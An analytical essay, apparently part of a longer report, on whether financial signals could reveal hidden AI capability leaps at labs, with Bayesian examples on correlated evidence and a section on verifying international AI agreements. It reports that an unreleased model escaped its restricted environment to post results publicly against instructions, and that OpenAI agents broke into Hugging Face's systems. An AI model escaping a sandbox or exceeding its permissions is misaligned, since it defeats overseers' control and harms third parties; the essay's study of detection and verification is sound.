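For comparison, we need a period when investors were putting large sums into the laboratories but, as far as we know, no laboratory was hiding a leap in capability. September to November 2025 is a reasonable choice, because no laboratory has since revealed that it was holding back a model like Mythos Preview in those months.

| | Mythos Preview, 24 February to 26 March 2026 | Mathematics model, 28 August to 8 September 2026 | Comparison, September to November 2025 |
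|---|---|---|---|
| Higher valuation of the laboratory | None | None known | OpenAI at about $500 billion, Anthropic at about $350 billion |
| Large deal made public | None known (Anthropic agreed a Broadcom deal in March, but its terms seem to have come out later) | None known | Nvidia's plan to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, and Anthropic's $30 billion order from Microsoft |
| New quarterly accounts covering any of the period | None | None | Alphabet's and Microsoft's, in late October |

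In these rows, the comparison period, autumn 2025, looks far more like a period with a secret breakthrough than either of the real ones does.

Some signals were missing because of when companies report their results. Alphabet and Amazon, which own large stakes in Anthropic, report around the start of February and again in late April, so they published no results while Mythos Preview was secret. Nvidia and Broadcom published results during that time, but for quarters that had ended by early February. These signals would have been missing with or without a hidden model, so their absence isn't evidence against one.

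The only striking market signal around that time was the February fall in cybersecurity shares, which had a public cause and began before most of Anthropic's staff had access to the new model.

The table omits Astra because the start of its secret period is unknown, but its history shows how little spending may reveal about research. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks and held back its larger runs until late August. A laboratory that rents chips under long contracts pays for them whether or not it is training a model, so an outsider reading the bills would probably not have noticed the pause.

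### Counting the false alarms

An outsider could have flagged any laboratory that reached a record valuation within two months of a public deal worth at least $30 billion. This rule would have flagged OpenAI and Anthropic in the autumn of 2025 but missed Mythos Preview and the mathematics model. It would have flagged Anthropic again in late May 2026, after the SpaceX contract and the $965 billion funding round, seven weeks after the company had publicly described Mythos Preview's capabilities.

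That is a poor record, but two cases are too few to measure how often the rule works. Even if the rule detected three-quarters of hidden models, it would miss two in a row one time in 16. Both secrets also became public unusually quickly. A laboratory that hid a model for two years would leave more accounts and contracts to examine, but it might not have disclosed the model yet.

False alarms matter because hidden leaps are rare. For example, if an outsider watched three laboratories for a year, four of the 36 laboratory-months might contain a hidden leap. A rule that caught two of those four and also flagged a quarter of the other 32 months would raise ten alarms, eight of them false. An alarm would therefore raise the probability of a leap only from 11% to 20%.

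Periods with nothing hidden are also hard to find. In February 2026, *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) described an internal OpenAI model's attempts at ten research problems. In May, OpenAI announced that another unreleased model had disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) mentions an unreleased research version of Claude. Fortune reports that another, unnamed OpenAI model played a key role in the Hugging Face break-in and that OpenAI has since deactivated it. Some of these models may have been far better than the public ones, but companies describe their internal models selectively, so outsiders can't be certain which months had no such model.

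### What an observer should have believed on 25 March

This calculation estimates what an outsider could have concluded the day before the Mythos leak. It starts with a 10% probability of a hidden leap at Anthropic and, as before, uses illustrative likelihood ratios.

| Evidence on 25 March | Chance if there is a hidden leap | Chance if there isn't | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity shares fell after a public product launch | 60% | 60% | 1.00 |
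| No new valuation for a month | 90% | 92% | 0.98 |
| No leak for a month | 70% | 98% | 0.71 |

Multiplying the ratios gives about 0.70, which lowers the probability from 10% to 7%. A careful observer would have become less worried just before the disclosure. The update was reasonable, because a quiet month is slightly more likely when there is nothing to leak, but it moved the estimate in the wrong direction in the case where we know the dates best.

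The earliest hints in these cases came from outside the financial record. For Mythos Preview they came from an unsecured data store, and for Astra from a reporter's anonymous sources. The model that disproved Erdős's conjecture published some of its own work. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked this model to improve the training of a small language model and to post the results only on the company's internal chat. The model spent an hour finding a way out of its restricted environment and posted them on the public code site GitHub. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other people had already seen the method and later used it in record-setting entries to a public contest. Someone following that contest could have seen the hidden model's work before OpenAI explained where it came from.

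### Several signals from one rumour

Several weak signals about a laboratory may not add up to a strong one, because they often have the same cause.

Suppose a rumour that a laboratory has a remarkable model is 60% likely to circulate if the model exists and 20% if it doesn't. The outsider watches for three signals: a higher quote for the laboratory's private shares, a jump in a small supplier's share price and a cluster of bets on an early launch. Each has an 80% chance of appearing if the rumour is circulating and 10% if it isn't.

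The chance of seeing any one signal is then

with the model: 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 52%

without the model: 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 24%

This gives a likelihood ratio of about 2.17. An outsider who treats the three signals as independent would cube that ratio to get about 10.2, which raises a 10% probability to 53%.

But the signals aren't independent, because the rumour tends to produce all of them together. The chance of seeing all three is actually

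with the model: 0.6 × 0.8³ + 0.4 × 0.1³ = 30.8%

without the model: 0.2 × 0.8³ + 0.8 × 0.1³ = 10.3%

The correct ratio is about 2.98, and the probability rises only to 25%.

| Signals seen | Probability if the outsider multiplies | Probability allowing for the rumour |
|---|---|---|
| One | 19% | 19% |
| Two | 34% | 24% |
| Three | 53% | 25% |

The third signal adds almost nothing, because by then the outsider is nearly sure that a rumour is circulating, and another reaction to it provides little evidence that the rumour is true. Even a hundred such signals couldn't raise the combined ratio above 3, the ratio for the rumour itself.

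In September, OpenAI began its mathematics effort after hearing a rumour that someone had solved two of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers prizes. OpenAI later realised that the rumour was about Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, and Tristan Buckmaster, a professor at New York University. They had settled a related question about fluids without viscosity, a major result but not one of the prize problems. OpenAI had meanwhile put thousands of AI agents to work. If an investor had bought shares because of the same rumour, and an analyst had noticed OpenAI's extra computing, each could easily have taken the other's evidence as confirmation, even though both came from one mistaken rumour.

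### Several signals from the same customers

Customer demand is an even more misleading common cause, because it often rises at laboratories with no hidden leap. Suppose the three signals are now a large compute order, a higher capex forecast from a supplier and a higher valuation. Each again has an 80% chance of appearing if demand has surged and a 10% chance if it hasn't. A surge is 70% likely at a laboratory with a hidden leap and 60% likely at one without.

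Together, the three signals have a likelihood ratio of about 1.17, which raises the probability from 10% to 11.5%. An outsider who gave each signal the ratio of 2.17 from the previous example and multiplied the three ratios would have estimated 53% again.

If the laboratory's published revenue already shows that demand has surged, the order, the forecast and the valuation in this example add no further information. The 2025 comparison period looks like such a case, because both laboratories were growing quickly.

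When the common cause isn't known, an outsider can at least check the dates and sources. Four cybersecurity shares that fall the morning after one news report should count as one signal. An order that suppliers were negotiating before the rumour began is more likely to be separate evidence, though it may still come from ordinary demand.

### Projects that would leave even less

Anthropic and OpenAI are relatively easy to watch because they need outsiders' money and rent much of their compute. A large company that funds a project from its own profits doesn't have to show the model to new investors or agree with them on a price for it. If Google DeepMind ran such a project on Alphabet's own chips, there would be no deal however capable the model was, so the absence of a suspicious deal would be little evidence against hidden capability.

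A state could hide even more, because it can pay for the work from a secret budget, use its own buildings and order companies to keep quiet. The United States publishes only overall totals for its intelligence spending. A government project still needs chips, electricity and researchers, so customs records, power use and the sudden disappearance of well-known scientists from public work may be better evidence than anything in a company's accounts. Customs records and power use would be weaker evidence if the project borrowed chips from existing civilian data centres.

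Advances that need little extra compute are the hardest to detect financially. OpenAI says the tokens (the units of text that models process) used to find Astra's ten mathematical results would cost customers roughly $2,000. In the much larger Navier–Stokes effort, the agents produced about 300 billion tokens of output across all the problems they attempted, which would cost $9 million at an assumed $30 per million tokens. OpenAI's reported revenue and margin for the first quarter of 2026 imply costs of about $12.7 billion, so the effort would be about 0.07% of a quarter's costs. Including the text that the agents read would raise the total, but even ten times $9 million would be less than 1% of a quarter's costs.

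Those figures leave out the cost of training the models, which was probably enormous. But OpenAI would have had to rent chips for training even if the models had disappointed. It spent very little extra because they turned out well.

### Financial monitoring in proposals for AI agreements

Governments enforcing an agreement on AI development would have more to work with than public accounts. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Akash Wasil and colleagues, 2024) examines ten ways to detect unauthorised training runs and data centres. It classes five of them as needing little or no cooperation from the suspected country: financial intelligence, remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring and customs data analysis.

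Financial intelligence can include bank transfers and payments that investors never see. It might show that a company with no known AI business had paid for thousands of chips. A government could try to hide such purchases by using shell companies or buying from its own manufacturers. A payment for chips also doesn't show what anyone later ran on them.

The other methods in the paper need more access. Inspectors could visit data centres, chip factories and AI developers if the country agreed. Hardware rules could also let authorities track where chips are or require chips to report how they are used. The two verification studies discussed earlier also rely on physical evidence, such as chips and power use.

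Combining these methods helps most when they can fail for different reasons. A suspicious payment, a customs record and a jump in electricity use are fairly separate checks on whether a large data centre exists, because hiding one doesn't automatically hide the others, so an analyst can roughly multiply their likelihood ratios. But all three may follow from a company's decision to serve more customers, so as evidence of what the data centre is doing, they should count for little more than one signal.

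Financial monitoring would therefore be most useful for deciding where to send inspectors. Somebody would still have to test a model, or hear from a person who had, to learn that it could do what Mythos Preview or the mathematics model did. An inspector who visited OpenAI on 27 August 2026 would have found that the mathematics model's training had not begun. If the inspector had returned on 5 September, they could have watched the model finish the proof.
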